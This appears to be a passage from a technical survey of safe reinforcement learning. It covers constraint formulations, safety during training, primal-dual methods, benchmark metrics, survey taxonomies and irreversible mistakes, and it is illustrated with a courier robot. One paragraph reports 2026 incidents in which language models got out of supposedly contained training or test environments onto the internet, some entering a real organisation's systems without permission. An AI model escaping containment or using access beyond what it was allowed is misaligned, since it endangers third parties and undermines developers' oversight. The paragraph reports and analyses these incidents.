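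The adversary's worst model may give probability zero to states that the robot can reach, usually when things have gone well. In those states, a common planning method prepares for the worst possible outcome. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) shows that this caution is unnecessary, because its method lowers the expected cost in those states without making the overall CVaR worse.

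### Hazards outside the set

A robust guarantee holds only if the real environment is in the uncertainty set. Suppose the courier takes the ledge on 62.5% of trips because its set allows fall probabilities up to 0.08. If ice raises the true probability to 0.2, the expected cost is 12.5, two and a half times the budget. A larger set would have covered the ice, but it might also rule out every policy. For example, no policy would meet the budget if the set allowed a fall probability of 0.08 on every route.

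Making the set larger doesn't always add the missing hazard. In the CVaR formula, the adversary can only multiply the probabilities of trajectories, so a trajectory with probability zero keeps probability zero for every positive $\alpha$. Sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another, have the same limitation. If the robot never falls on the long way in the estimated model, no radius will include a model in which it does. Sets based on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, can include such models. With a radius of 0.01, the set includes models in which the robot falls on the long way with probability 0.01.

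Even a robust constraint works only for states the designer has included in the model. If the courier's model has no state in which the robot lands on a pedestrian, every model in the set omits that accident. If the state exists but has no cost, the constraint still won't prevent the accident.

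## Safety while learning versus safety of the finished policy

The guarantees so far mostly describe a single policy, but an agent that learns by trial and error runs many policies before it settles on one. Suppose the courier takes the ledge on 500 training trips and then learns to take the long way. Its finished policy has a cost of zero, but during training it has a $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%, chance of falling at least once, and it falls five times on average.

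Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ be the policies that the agent runs in $K$ training episodes. A designer can ask for any of the following, listed roughly from the weakest to the strictest:

| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| The last policy is safe | $J_c(\pi_K) \le d$ |
| A random mixture of the policies is safe | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_c(\pi_k) \le d$ |
| Total violation grows slowly | $\sum_k \max(0,\, J_c(\pi_k) - d)$ grows more slowly than $K$ |
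| Every policy executed is safe | $J_c(\pi_k) \le d$ for every $k$ |
| Every step is safe | $c(s_t, a_t) \le w$ at every step of every episode |

To run the random mixture, the agent picks one of its $K$ training policies at random and follows it for an episode.

The order is only rough. An agent that takes the corridor on 499 trips and the long way on the last one ends with a safe policy, but the mixture of its policies has an average cost of 9.98, almost twice the budget of 5. If the total violation grows slowly, nearly all the policies are close to the budget or within it, but the last one could still be an exception. A limit on every step keeps the total within budget only if the limit is low enough, as the corridor example showed.

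An agent that runs only safe policies during training can still have many accidents, because "always take the ledge" is within a budget of 5 and so counts as safe. Of the five requirements, only the limit on every step rules out spending all 500 training trips on the ledge.

### Violations that cancel out

Theorists often measure safety during learning by adding up violations over episodes. As with the per-step limits that Wei and colleagues studied, the total depends heavily on whether a cautious episode can cancel an unsafe one. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call the measure weak if it can and strong if it can't. In terms of cost, the two versions are

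$$V_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad V_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

Reward also has a weak and a strong regret, which add up how far each policy's return falls short of the best safe policy's. An unsafe policy can have a higher return than the best safe one, so its contribution to the weak regret can be negative.

Suppose the ledge is closed, the budget is 5, and the courier alternates between the corridor and the long way. The corridor earns 8 and costs 10, which is 5 over budget. The long way earns 6 and costs 0, which is 5 under. The best safe policy picks each route with probability 1/2 and earns 7 on average. After 500 trips, the alternating courier's weak violation and weak regret are both zero, although it was over budget on 250 trips. Its strong violation is $250 \times 5 = 1{,}250$.

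Müller and colleagues argue that weak regret is unsuitable when there is no simulator, because driving very carefully in one episode doesn't undo a crash in the one before. They are right about crashes, but strong violation doesn't measure harm exactly either. A courier that tosses a coin before every trip has a strong violation of zero, because it follows a single policy with an expected cost of exactly 5. Yet it scrapes the wall about 2,500 times in 500 trips, the same as the courier that alternates.

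Strong violation measures whether each policy would be acceptable on its own. This matters to an owner who may stop training at any point and keep the current policy. The owner of the alternating courier has an even chance of ending up with a robot that scrapes the wall ten times on every trip.

### Why multiplier methods oscillate

Alternation like this is a real problem for methods that adjust a policy and a Lagrange multiplier together, which theorists call primal-dual methods. The courier shows how it comes about. Suppose the ledge is open again, the budget is 0.5, and the courier takes the ledge with probability $x$ and the long way otherwise. The Lagrangian is

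$$\mathcal{L}(x, \lambda) = 6 + 4x - \lambda\,(x - 0.5)$$

The algorithm raises $x$ when the fine $\lambda$ is below 4 and lowers it when above. At the same time, it raises $\lambda$ when $x$ is above 0.5 and lowers it when below. The solution is $x = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 4$, but the algorithm circles this point without converging to it.

Suppose that $x$ starts at 0.5 and the fine at 3. This fine is too low, so the courier takes the ledge more often and goes over budget, which makes the fine rise. When the fine reaches 4, $x$ stops rising, but the courier is then furthest over budget, so the fine keeps rising and $x$ starts to fall. When $x$ is back at 0.5, the fine is about 5, so $x$ keeps falling and the same thing happens in the other direction.

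$x$ averages 0.5 over a full cycle, so the random mixture meets the budget even though the current policy exceeds it half the time. This explains why earlier theorems about primal-dual methods bounded only the weak regret. Müller and colleagues stress that better proofs wouldn't have helped, because the algorithms themselves oscillate. In their simulations, a higher learning rate made the oscillations faster but didn't change their size.

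### Damping the oscillations

An algorithm has last-iterate convergence if its current policy approaches the optimal safe policy, and not just the average over all the policies so far. Müller and colleagues achieve this by adding a regularisation term to the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau(\pi, \lambda) = \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) + \tau\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, which is higher the more random its actions are, and $\tau$ is a small positive number. The policy maximises $\mathcal{L}_\tau$, so the entropy term discourages extremes such as always taking the ledge. The multiplier minimises $\mathcal{L}_\tau$, so the $\lambda^2$ term pulls the fine towards zero. Together, the two terms damp the oscillations, as friction does for a pendulum.

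The friction also changes where the algorithm converges. With $\tau = 0.01$, the courier ends up taking the ledge on about 54% of its trips, although the budget allows only 50%. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this error but damps the oscillations more slowly. Müller and colleagues prove that, if the algorithm can calculate each policy's return and cost exactly, it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best return and of every limit after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ updates. Halving the error would take about a thousand times as many updates. The result holds for any number of constraints, whereas an earlier proof for a similar algorithm covered only one.

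They prove that, for an agent that has to learn the environment as it goes, strong regret and strong violation are both at most of order $K^{0.93}$ after $K$ episodes. This was the first such bound for a primal-dual method, though a weak one. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) improved it to order $\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Efroni and colleagues had already reached $\sqrt{K}$ in 2020 with linear programming, but their algorithm is too slow for large problems.

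Stradi and colleagues switch the penalty for each constraint between two values. It is zero if an optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost is within the limit, and a fixed high value otherwise. To handle these abrupt changes, they update the policy with a method designed for rewards that an adversary can change in every episode.

The improvement from $K^{0.93}$ to $\sqrt{K}$ is large. Ignoring constants, over a million episodes the first bound allows a total violation of about 380,000 and the second allows 1,000. Every policy that exceeds its budget by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.1 to the total, so the second bound allows at most 10,000 such policies, or 1% of the episodes. The first would allow 3.8 million, which is more than the number of episodes, so it doesn't limit how often such policies are used. But $\sqrt{K}$ still grows without limit as $K$ increases, and the theorem allows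 all of the violation to occur in the first few episodes.

The simulations in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* are small, with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the run, while the regularised one stabilised. However, the ordinary algorithm had lower weak regret. Müller and colleagues chose the settings by trial and error because those in the theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

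### Measuring safety during training

Most benchmarks report the cost of the final policy, which does not measure accidents during training. Ray and colleagues therefore added the cost rate to OpenAI's Safety Gym in 2019 as a second measure. It is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the total number of steps. If the cost rate multiplied by the average episode length is at most the limit $d$, training episodes stayed within the limit on average.

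This condition is the same as for the random mixture, and it has the same weakness. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a training run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. They also note that early accidents can have little effect on the average over a very long run. A courier that falls five times in 500 trips has an average cost of 1 per trip. If it then takes the long way 99,500 times, the average drops to 0.005, even though the number of falls hasn't changed.

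"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" counts all costs, including those within the budget, because equal costs usually mean equal harm whether or not the budget allows them. On the 18 Safety Gym tasks, PPO and TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had about a quarter of ordinary PPO's cost rate during training, and CPO had about 65% of it. The final policies of the two multiplier methods compared much more favorably with ordinary PPO's on excess cost, partly because excess cost excludes costs within the budget.

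Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed measuring how long an agent stays unsafe at a time. For each training episode, they divide the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps by the length of the episode. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over the worst batches, separately for each third of training. They reason that an agent that briefly touches the edge of a forbidden area learns where the edge is, while one that wanders inside does more harm and learns less.

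They tested five algorithms on a task in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the middle of a circle, but most of the circle is forbidden. Each unsafe step costs 1, an episode has at most 50 steps, and the budget is 5. These are the results at the hardest level, averaged over three training runs:

| Algorithm | Cost of the final policy | Cost per step over all training | Longest unsafe run in the last third of training, as a share of the episode |
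|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with multiplier | 9.00 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| CPO | 8.28 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| SAC with multiplier | 6.29 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| WCSAC, which limits CVaR | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| SAC-LB, which uses a barrier penalty | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The first and last measures rank the algorithms in opposite orders. CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but WCSAC's worst unsafe runs lasted about half an episode and CPO's about a fifth. The comparison is slightly uneven because CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collected one. But the highest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value, so this difference should have raised CPO's figure.

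A short unsafe run doesn't mean that an agent is safe. TRPO with a multiplier had the lowest value in the table because it had learned to cross the forbidden area in a straight line, which took about nine steps every time. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading their measure together with the cost curve, which reveals this behavior. The measure also equates severity with duration. A fall from the ledge lasts a single step, so it would score better than ten scrapes in a row, even though its cost is ten times as high.

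### Training cost and test cost in recent experiments

Whether training and test costs differ depends partly on how an algorithm collects its data. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn from data collected by the policy they are currently improving, so the two costs are about the same at any point in training. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can reuse old data and can collect new data with a more exploratory policy. They usually need less data as a result, but the exploratory policy may be much less safe than the policy being tested.

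*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) reports the cost incurred during learning separately from the cost of the finished policy. Its algorithm, COX-Q, limits how far the exploring policy may depart from the current one whenever the predicted cost would exceed the budget. The paper compares COX-Q with ORAC, a 2025 algorithm that explores optimistically without enforcing a cost limit on the data it collects.

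The clearest results come from three simulated driving tasks: overtaking on a motorway, turning at a crossroads without traffic lights, and joining a road at a T-junction. Li and colleagues trained each algorithm once per task and then tested it on 2,000 drives. Adding up the three tasks, and counting collisions and departures from the road as accidents, gives the following totals:

| Algorithm | Accidents in training | Accidents in 6,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time |
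|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy, with multiplier) | 14,179 | 918 | 0 |
| SAC with multiplier | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL (deliberately high cost estimates) | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

In tests alone, ORAC is clearly better than CAL, with 101 fewer accidents, but it had 6,683 more in training. If the training had taken place on real roads, the finished ORAC car would have needed about 400,000 drives for its lower accident rate to make up for those extra accidents. Some of its advantage in the tests may also come from failing to finish drives, since it ran out of time on 887 of the 2,000 overtaking drives.

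COX-Q had the fewest accidents in the tests and nearly the fewest in training. Each task had only one training run, so the small differences could easily be due to chance. The training totals also leave out the first 5,120 steps, when the agent has learned the least.

On tasks with a speed limit, where Li and colleagues did ten runs per algorithm, COX-Q kept its training cost near or below the budget for most of training. It did less well on navigation tasks, where the robot incurs costs only occasionally. Early in training, it had too little experience of these costs to predict them well and underestimated them, so both the exploring policy and the tested one went over budget. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, these poor estimates are the main obstacle, more than the way the agent explores.

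### What the agent needs to know in advance

Any safety guarantee that covers the first training episode has to come from prior knowledge because, as Müller and colleagues note, an agent that knows nothing can't tell that an action is unsafe without trying it.

Zhao and colleagues divide methods for per-step limits into those that are safe only after convergence and those that require every intermediate policy to be safe. Methods in the second group either confine the agent to policies that the designer can show in advance to be safe, for instance with a barrier function, or start from one safe policy and explore outwards from it. The first approach requires more knowledge of the environment, while the second tends to explore more cautiously.

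The survey lists what each method assumes. Some need the robot's equations of motion, and one needs a "digital twin", a simulator that predicts what the robot will do. Safety Layer assumes that costs are linear, which probably explains some of the unsafe steps it still took in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, shows how an agent can work outwards from a known safe policy. It keeps a set of models that fit the data so far. For a policy $\pi'$ that it already considers safe, it calculates $P(\pi')$, the highest expected cost under any of those models. It then accepts a new policy $\pi$ if

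$$P(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d$$

where $D(\pi, \pi')$ is an upper bound on how much more the new policy could cost, given how much its actions differ from those of $\pi'$. If the old policy costs at most 3 and the budget is 5, the agent can accept any policy with $D \le 2$. As it gathers data, fewer models fit, $P$ falls, and the agent can move further away. At first it ignores reward and goes wherever its model is least certain, because an agent that only pursued reward might never learn enough to enlarge its safe set.

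The bound $D$ works only if the environment is smooth, meaning that a small change in an action makes at most a proportionally small change in the cost and in what happens next. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that walks 50 cm from an edge and considers walking at 49 cm. It doesn't help the courier choose between the three routes, because the courier can't learn how slippery the ledge is from any number of trips along the long way.

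Even with smoothness, the agent may still miss the best safe policy. Vignola and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to the best policy it can reach from its starting point through an unbroken series of safe ones. If a slow and a fast way of taking a bend are both safe but everything in between makes the car skid, an agent that starts slowly may never discover the fast way.

Designers also have to obtain the initial model and the safe starting policy. For the remote-controlled race car, the researchers built their initial model from recordings of earlier drives. A designer can also use a simulator if there is a known limit on how far it differs from reality. The theorem doesn't cover accidents that happen while people are collecting the recordings or checking the simulator.

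### When training is supposed to be contained

The usual alternative is to train the agent where its mistakes can do no harm. Only the final policy then needs to be safe, provided the containment works. Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that training would gradually move into the real world anyway, because interactions between people and AI systems are hard to simulate.

In 2026, several language models reached real systems from environments that their developers or testers had assumed were contained. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). This was OpenAI's second pause. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that security upgrades OpenAI had made after an earlier incident involving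 the AI company Hugging Face had proved insufficient. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had got onto the internet during a security test and entered a real organisation's systems without permission. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), which covers these and a fourth case, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

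## How surveys have classified safe reinforcement learning since 2015

Surveys of safe reinforcement learning divide the field in different ways. Some sort methods by what the agent optimises, and others by the form of the constraint, the strength of the guarantee or the stage of training at which it applies. An engineer who wants to prevent one kind of accident may have to look under a different heading in each survey.

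Four surveys have put *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, under four different headings. In the paper, an agent may explore only in ways that leave it able to return to where it started with a chosen probability.

### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning in 2015 as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. The definition is broad, but it excludes Heger's worst-case criterion, which their survey includes, because that criterion maximises the lowest return instead of the expected return.

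"A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning" (García and Fernández, 2015) found no established taxonomy and proposed one with two branches. Methods in the first change the objective, using a worst-case, risk-sensitive or constrained criterion, or a measure from finance such as value at risk. Methods in the second keep the objective and change how the agent explores. For example, the designer might start the agent from a teacher's examples, let a teacher step in when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, or steer the agent away from actions with erratic results.

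The objective and exploration branches overlap because changing an agent's objective also changes which actions it tries. García and Fernández concede that the exploration branch therefore includes the objective branch, and they separate the two by whether a method keeps the original objective. Constrained methods are hard to classify this way because a constrained agent still maximises expected return. García and Fernández admit that these methods might belong in the exploration branch, but they place them in the objective branch because they judge that adding a constraint changes the objective enough.

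The scheme groups methods by how they work, so a method's category indicates little about the harm it prevents. The survey lists a 2008 method for avoiding "fatal transitions" under teacher advice, in the exploration branch, but puts Moldovan and Abbeel's paper under the constrained criterion, in the objective branch. A reader looking for work on mistakes that the agent can't recover from would need to search both branches.

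### The form of the constraint

According to Brunke and colleagues, the literature grew from tens of papers to more than a thousand within a few years of the 2015 survey. Several later surveys cover only the constrained criterion and divide it into finer categories.

*Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) splits constraints into cumulative and instantaneous ones. A cumulative constraint limits the expected total cost, the average cost per step or the probability that the total exceeds a threshold. An instantaneous constraint applies at every step. It is explicit if the agent can check it with a formula before acting, as with storage capacity, and implicit if the agent has to learn how its actions affect the cost, as with network delays. Whether a constraint is explicit or implicit therefore depends on what the agent knows, and an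 implicit constraint becomes explicit once someone works out the formula.

The main division, between cumulative and instantaneous constraints, is less clear when requirements involve probabilities. Under these definitions, "at least 95% of runs have no unsafe step" is a cumulative constraint because it limits the probability that the number of unsafe steps reaches 1. "Each step is safe with probability 95%" is an instantaneous constraint, although both requirements are about single unsafe steps. The taxonomy also has no category for conditional value at risk or for limits that must hold under every model in a set.

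Wachi and colleagues list seven formulations. Three must hold almost surely: a limit on the total cost, a fixed limit on each step and a changing limit on each step. They class the other four as averages:

- the expected total cost;
- the expected number of visits to unsafe states, possibly discounted;
- the probability of entering any unsafe state;
- the expected cost of each step.

A chance constraint belongs among the averages only because a probability is itself an expected value.

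The seven formulations don't cover limits on variance or rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "avoid this room unless the alarm is off". Wachi and colleagues briefly describe these as other formulations and leave them out of their theorems.

Kushwaha and colleagues use the constrained MDP as the framework for their survey, which first appeared in 2025 and was last revised in April 2026. They also describe per-step limits, failure probabilities, risk measures and temporal logic, but assume a limit on expected total cost unless they state otherwise. They treat robust reinforcement learning as a related area because it deals with uncertainty rather than explicit constraints. In 2015, planning for the worst-case model counted as part of safe reinforcement learning. The new boundary is hard to maintain because a robust constrained MDP has both an explicit constraint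 and an uncertain model.

### Three levels of guarantee

Brunke and colleagues cover control theory as well as reinforcement learning, and rank requirements by the strength of their guarantee. In the notation used for the courier, the levels are:

| Level | What the agent must achieve |
|---|---|
| III, guaranteed | $c(s_t,a_t) \le w$ at every step |
| II, probabilistic | $\Pr(c(s_t,a_t) \le w) \ge p$ at every step |
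| I, encouraged | a penalty discourages violations, or $J_c(\pi) \le d$ |

The standard constraint in reinforcement learning, a limit on expected total cost, is at the lowest level, alongside an ordinary penalty. A method can solve a constrained MDP perfectly and still only "encourage" safety in this sense, because the limit doesn't guarantee that any particular step is safe.

The ranking reflects a difference between control engineering and reinforcement learning. Control engineers usually start with a model of how the robot moves, which they can use to prove that a constraint always holds, or holds with high probability. Reinforcement learning methods often start without such a model, and Brunke and colleagues generally place them at Level I.

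The levels rank types of requirement, and a higher-level requirement isn't always stricter. The corridor satisfies a Level III limit of 1 per step, yet it breaks the Level I budget of 5 per trip. A Level I budget of zero is as strict as a guarantee. A Level II requirement can also allow more accidents than a Level I requirement. A robot whose steps are each 99.9% safe may still have a violation in every 1,000-step run, which a small budget on the expected number of unsafe steps would rule out.

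The levels don't measure how severe the harm would be either. A guarantee that a robot never scratches its paint is at Level III, while a 99.99% chance at each step of not hitting a pedestrian is at Level II.

### When safety has to begin

Zhao and colleagues consider only per-step limits, and divide methods by whether they are safe during training or only after it. Wachi and colleagues include the same distinction in their table of algorithms. They observe that methods with a guarantee during training typically require a limit to hold at every step with probability 1, while methods that aim for safety after convergence usually limit a total over many steps. In principle, either kind of limit could be used with either timing.

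The two surveys sometimes disagree about when a method is safe. RL-CBF uses a barrier function to correct a learning agent's actions. Zhao and colleagues put it among the methods that are safe after convergence, but Wachi and colleagues mark it as safe during training too. They may disagree because the method makes demanding assumptions about the robot's motion, and someone who accepts those assumptions can call it safe from the start.

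Wachi and colleagues count offline algorithms as safe during training because they learn from a fixed set of recorded data, without the agent acting. Three of the five offline algorithms they list for expected total cost are marked as safe during training but have no guarantee for the finished policy, so the agent could still act unsafely once deployed.

### Questions about research, and about several agents

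*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) organises the field around five questions, labelled "2H3W" for two hows and three whats. The questions are how an agent can find a safe policy, how much training data it needs, what applications exist, what benchmarks can test them, and what challenges remain.

These questions work well as a research agenda, but none of them is about what "safe" means. Gu and colleagues collect five definitions in their introduction. Two come from general reference works and describe protection from danger. Under the other three, a safe agent never reaches states that people have labelled unsafe, acts as people want it to, or keeps its errors reversible, a definition taken from Moldovan and Abbeel. The formal part of the survey then uses a constrained MDP with limits on expected cost. This suits the definition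 based on labelled states fairly well, but it contains nothing that corresponds to reversible errors. The survey's tables group methods as model-based or model-free, so a method that limits conditional value at risk appears beside methods that limit an average.

Gu and colleagues and Kushwaha and colleagues extend the constrained MDP to several agents, and three of the 2026 survey's five open problems concern this case. The extension raises the question of who is responsible for a shared accident. In Gu and colleagues' formulation, each agent has its own costs, which depend on the shared state and on that agent's own action. Suppose two courier robots step onto a narrow bridge from opposite ends at the same moment. Either step would be harmless if the other robot stayed where it was. Neither robot can incur a cost for the combination until the next time step, when the state includes both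 robots on the bridge and it may be too late to avoid a collision.

### What counts as a failure

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, define safety by the harm that trying an input can cause. They survey evolutionary algorithms and the design of experiments as well as reinforcement learning, so they use the term "input points", which can be policies, states or machine settings. An input is unsafe if trying it causes an irrecoverable loss, such as a broken machine or a threat to life. They distinguish this from an infeasible input, which is useless in practice but does no serious damage.

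For an agent in an MDP, Kim and colleagues' definition also includes the ability to return. A state is safe only if the agent can reach it through safe states and then get back, again through safe states, to a set of states it already knows to be safe. They call this ergodicity, which ordinarily means that every state can be reached from every other, including the dangerous ones.

The formal problem is less strict than the definition suggests. It gives the algorithm a budget of failures, often zero, and the algorithm must stop once it has used them up. Some of the reviewed work allows a fairly large number, such as when a failure is an expensive simulation crashing. A crash wastes money, but it is hard to call irrecoverable when somebody can restart the program. The budget also counts all failures equally, whether a failure is a crashed simulation or a death.

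Another difficulty is that the scheme labels every input either safe or unsafe. This suits a chemical mixture that always explodes, but taking the ledge ends well 99 times in 100. The scheme leaves whoever writes the safety function to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

### Hazards that are missing and hazards that look too small

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) surveys the safety of agents that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions. It follows an error through six stages: data and observations, state and memory, predictions, planning, action, and feedback that updates the model.

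Separating these stages distinguishes a hazard that the model no longer represents from one that it underestimates. In their example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view. If the model's internal state no longer contains the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. In other cases, the model represents the hazard but predicts too good an outcome. Planning makes this second error worse because the planner selects the action with the best predicted outcome, which tends to be one whose outcome the model overestimates.

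Wang and colleagues point out that a model can retain all the information required for a task and still lack information required for safety. The courier is an extreme case because falls don't affect its reward, so a model that learns only to predict reward doesn't have to represent falls.

The two errors need different remedies. Scaling up every predicted risk can correct an underestimate but, like the adversary in the CVaR formula, it can't add a hazard the model lacks. To find such a hazard, the owner needs better sensors, more varied data or a model that also learns to predict harm. The six stages don't help the owner decide how much risk to accept, which is the subject of most of the older classifications.

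### One paper under four headings

The surveys classify Moldovan and Abbeel's paper differently. García and Fernández treat it as a constrained criterion because it restricts the agent to policies that preserve the ability to return. Brunke and colleagues discuss it under safe exploration, among methods that they generally place at Level I, even though its requirement is probabilistic, like those at Level II. Gu and colleagues cite it among methods that use external knowledge to make exploration safe. Wachi and colleagues mention it among the formulations that they leave out of their framework.

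Each of these choices is defensible, because the paper's method restricts which policies the agent may use, does so while the agent explores, and needs a model of the environment. The table compares the classifications and shows where each one covers the ability to return or recover.

| Survey | What divides the field | What the division can't express | Where the ability to return or recover appears |
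|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández, 2015 | Change to the objective or to exploration | Which harm a method prevents | Constrained criterion |
| Kim and colleagues, 2021 | Irrecoverable loss or mere infeasibility | Degrees of harm | Definition of safety |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Limit on a total or on each step | Tail risk, uncertain models | No category |
| Brunke and colleagues, 2021 | Strength of the guarantee | Severity of the harm | Safe exploration, at Level I |
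| Gu and colleagues, 2022 | Five research questions | What "safe" means | One of five definitions; exploration with external knowledge |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | Safety during or after training | Limits on totals | No category |
| Wachi and colleagues, 2024 | Total or step; average or almost sure | Tail risk, uncertain models | Other formulations |
| Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026 | Type of constraint; one agent or several | Robustness without a constraint | A cost for entering failure states |
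| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Stage at which an error arises | How much risk is acceptable | No separate stage |

### From several criteria to one

In 2015, García and Fernández listed the constrained criterion as one of four options. They called it intuitively natural for safe exploration but warned that many of the resulting problems were computationally intractable. By 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues described the constrained MDP as the prevalent formalism. In Wachi and colleagues' table of representative work, nearly half of the entries limit expected total cost, and the rest are spread across six other formulations.

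Part of the explanation is mathematical convenience. An expected total cost has the same form as an expected return, so an algorithm can estimate both with the same tools and combine them with a multiplier. Researchers already had theorems for this case, and from 2017 they had CPO and other methods that worked with neural networks. OpenAI's 2019 benchmark gave them a common set of tasks with budgets on average cost.

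A separate cost also helps identify dangerous policies that the older criteria miss. García and Fernández describe Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.21 it moves in a direction it didn't choose, and some squares are error states that end the episode without any penalty. A policy that runs straight into an error state has no higher variance than one that runs to a goal, and the worst outcome is the same for every policy, so neither criterion can identify the dangerous policy. Adding a cost of 1 for entering an error state clearly distinguishes the two policies.

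Software has probably reinforced the trend. Wachi and colleagues note that engineers find it easiest to use an algorithm from one of the popular open-source libraries. Most of those algorithms limit total cost, either on average or almost surely, so an engineer who needs to limit cost at each step may end up limiting only the total.

Surveys have also reclassified some older work. García and Fernández listed Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 method as risk-sensitive, because it subtracts a weighted probability of failure from the return. Kushwaha and colleagues, summarising the 2015 scheme, cite the same method as an example of the constrained criterion. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the method can adjust the weight to meet a limit on risk, but the change shows that treating safety as a constraint has become the default.

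### How irreversibility became a leftover

Surveys still cite permanent damage to explain why safety matters. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, call it an irreversible failure if their robot drops its glass. Their formal model, however, treats dropping the glass as a step whose cost is above the limit, whether or not the damage is permanent.

Kushwaha and colleagues include entering an "irrecoverable" state among the failures whose probability a designer may want to limit. The agent incurs a cost of 1 when it does so, and its expected total cost must stay below $\delta$. They acknowledge that, with discounting, this total is only "essentially" the probability of failure. A policy that is certain to fail late can therefore still meet the limit.

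The designer also has to know in advance which states are irrecoverable. That depends on what every possible policy could do from a state, whereas a cost function normally records what happens at one step. The constraint is easy to write down once these states are known, but most of the difficulty lies in identifying them. This is probably why a requirement that the agent be able to return fits so badly into classifications based on totals, averages and per-step limits.

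The theory also leaves the problem aside because of an assumption about the environment. Wachi and colleagues explain that conventional reinforcement learning algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy can always take the agent from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Mistakes are not permanent in episodic benchmarks either, because every episode ends in a reset.

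## Catastrophe avoidance and irreversible mistakes

Without resets, an accident can be irreversible, catastrophic, or both, and the two properties are easy to confuse. A transition is irreversible if no policy can return the agent to its earlier state. A harm is catastrophic if later good behaviour can't make up for it.

For an owner with one robot, a fall that destroys it is both catastrophic and irreversible. Handing over a parcel is irreversible, since the robot can't take it back, but it is the purpose of the trip. A dosing program might put a patient through a week of agony that leaves no lasting damage. The patient's body returns to its earlier state, but the week is irreparable because good treatment afterwards doesn't make up for it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses "catastrophe" for errors that are irreparable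 in this sense.

### When a fall ends all future trips

Suppose a fall destroys the courier. The customer still pays 10 for that trip, but there are no more trips. If the owner plans $n$ trips, the long way earns $6n$ and the ledge earns, on average,

$$10\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{n-1}) = 1000\,(1 - 0.99^n)$$

| Planned trips | Long way earns | Ledge earns | Chance that the ledge robot survives |
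|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 95.6 | 90% |
| 100 | 600 | 634.0 | 37% |
| 113 | 678 | 678.8 | 32% |
| 114 | 684 | 682.0 | 32% |
| 500 | 3,000 | 993.4 | 0.7% |

The ledge earns more for up to 113 trips and less for 114 or more. Its average total never exceeds 1,000, however many trips the owner plans.

An agent that maximises total reward protects itself only to avoid losing future reward. Each trip along the ledge earns 4 more than the long way but carries a 1% risk of a fall that ends all future reward, so the ledge is worth taking whenever the remaining trips are worth less than 400. The best plan is to take the long way until 51 trips remain and the ledge from then on. Over 114 trips, this plan earns 779 on average, and the robot has a 40% chance of falling. If there are people under the ledge, the owner won't want a robot that starts taking this risk near the end of its working life.

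### Requiring a way back

The ergodicity assumption, that some policy leads from any state to any other, rules out irreversible outcomes such as a destroyed robot. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) criticizes researchers for presenting it as a harmless technicality when most physical systems violate it. Exploration methods that rely on the assumption favor rarely visited states and would break a real machine before learning much. By contrast, a person learning to fly a model helicopter at first stays low enough to switch it off safely.

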